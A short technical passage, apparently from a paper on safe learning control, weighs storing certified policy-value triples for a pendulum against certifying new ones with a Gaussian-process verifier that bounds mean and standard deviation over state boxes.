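Storing the triples would be easier than certifying new ones. For the pendulum, it means keeping one small policy network, one table of v and one number per round, and running the landing test for each triple. To certify new triples, a verifier that replaces the grid has to bound the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation over whole boxes of states, and the formulas for both gain terms with every measurement. Joint training would also have to use the upper confidence bound instead of the mean, or it would produce functions that decrease according to the model but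 fail the check wherever data are scarce. Data are scarce just outside the current regions, where the learner most needs a new certificate.
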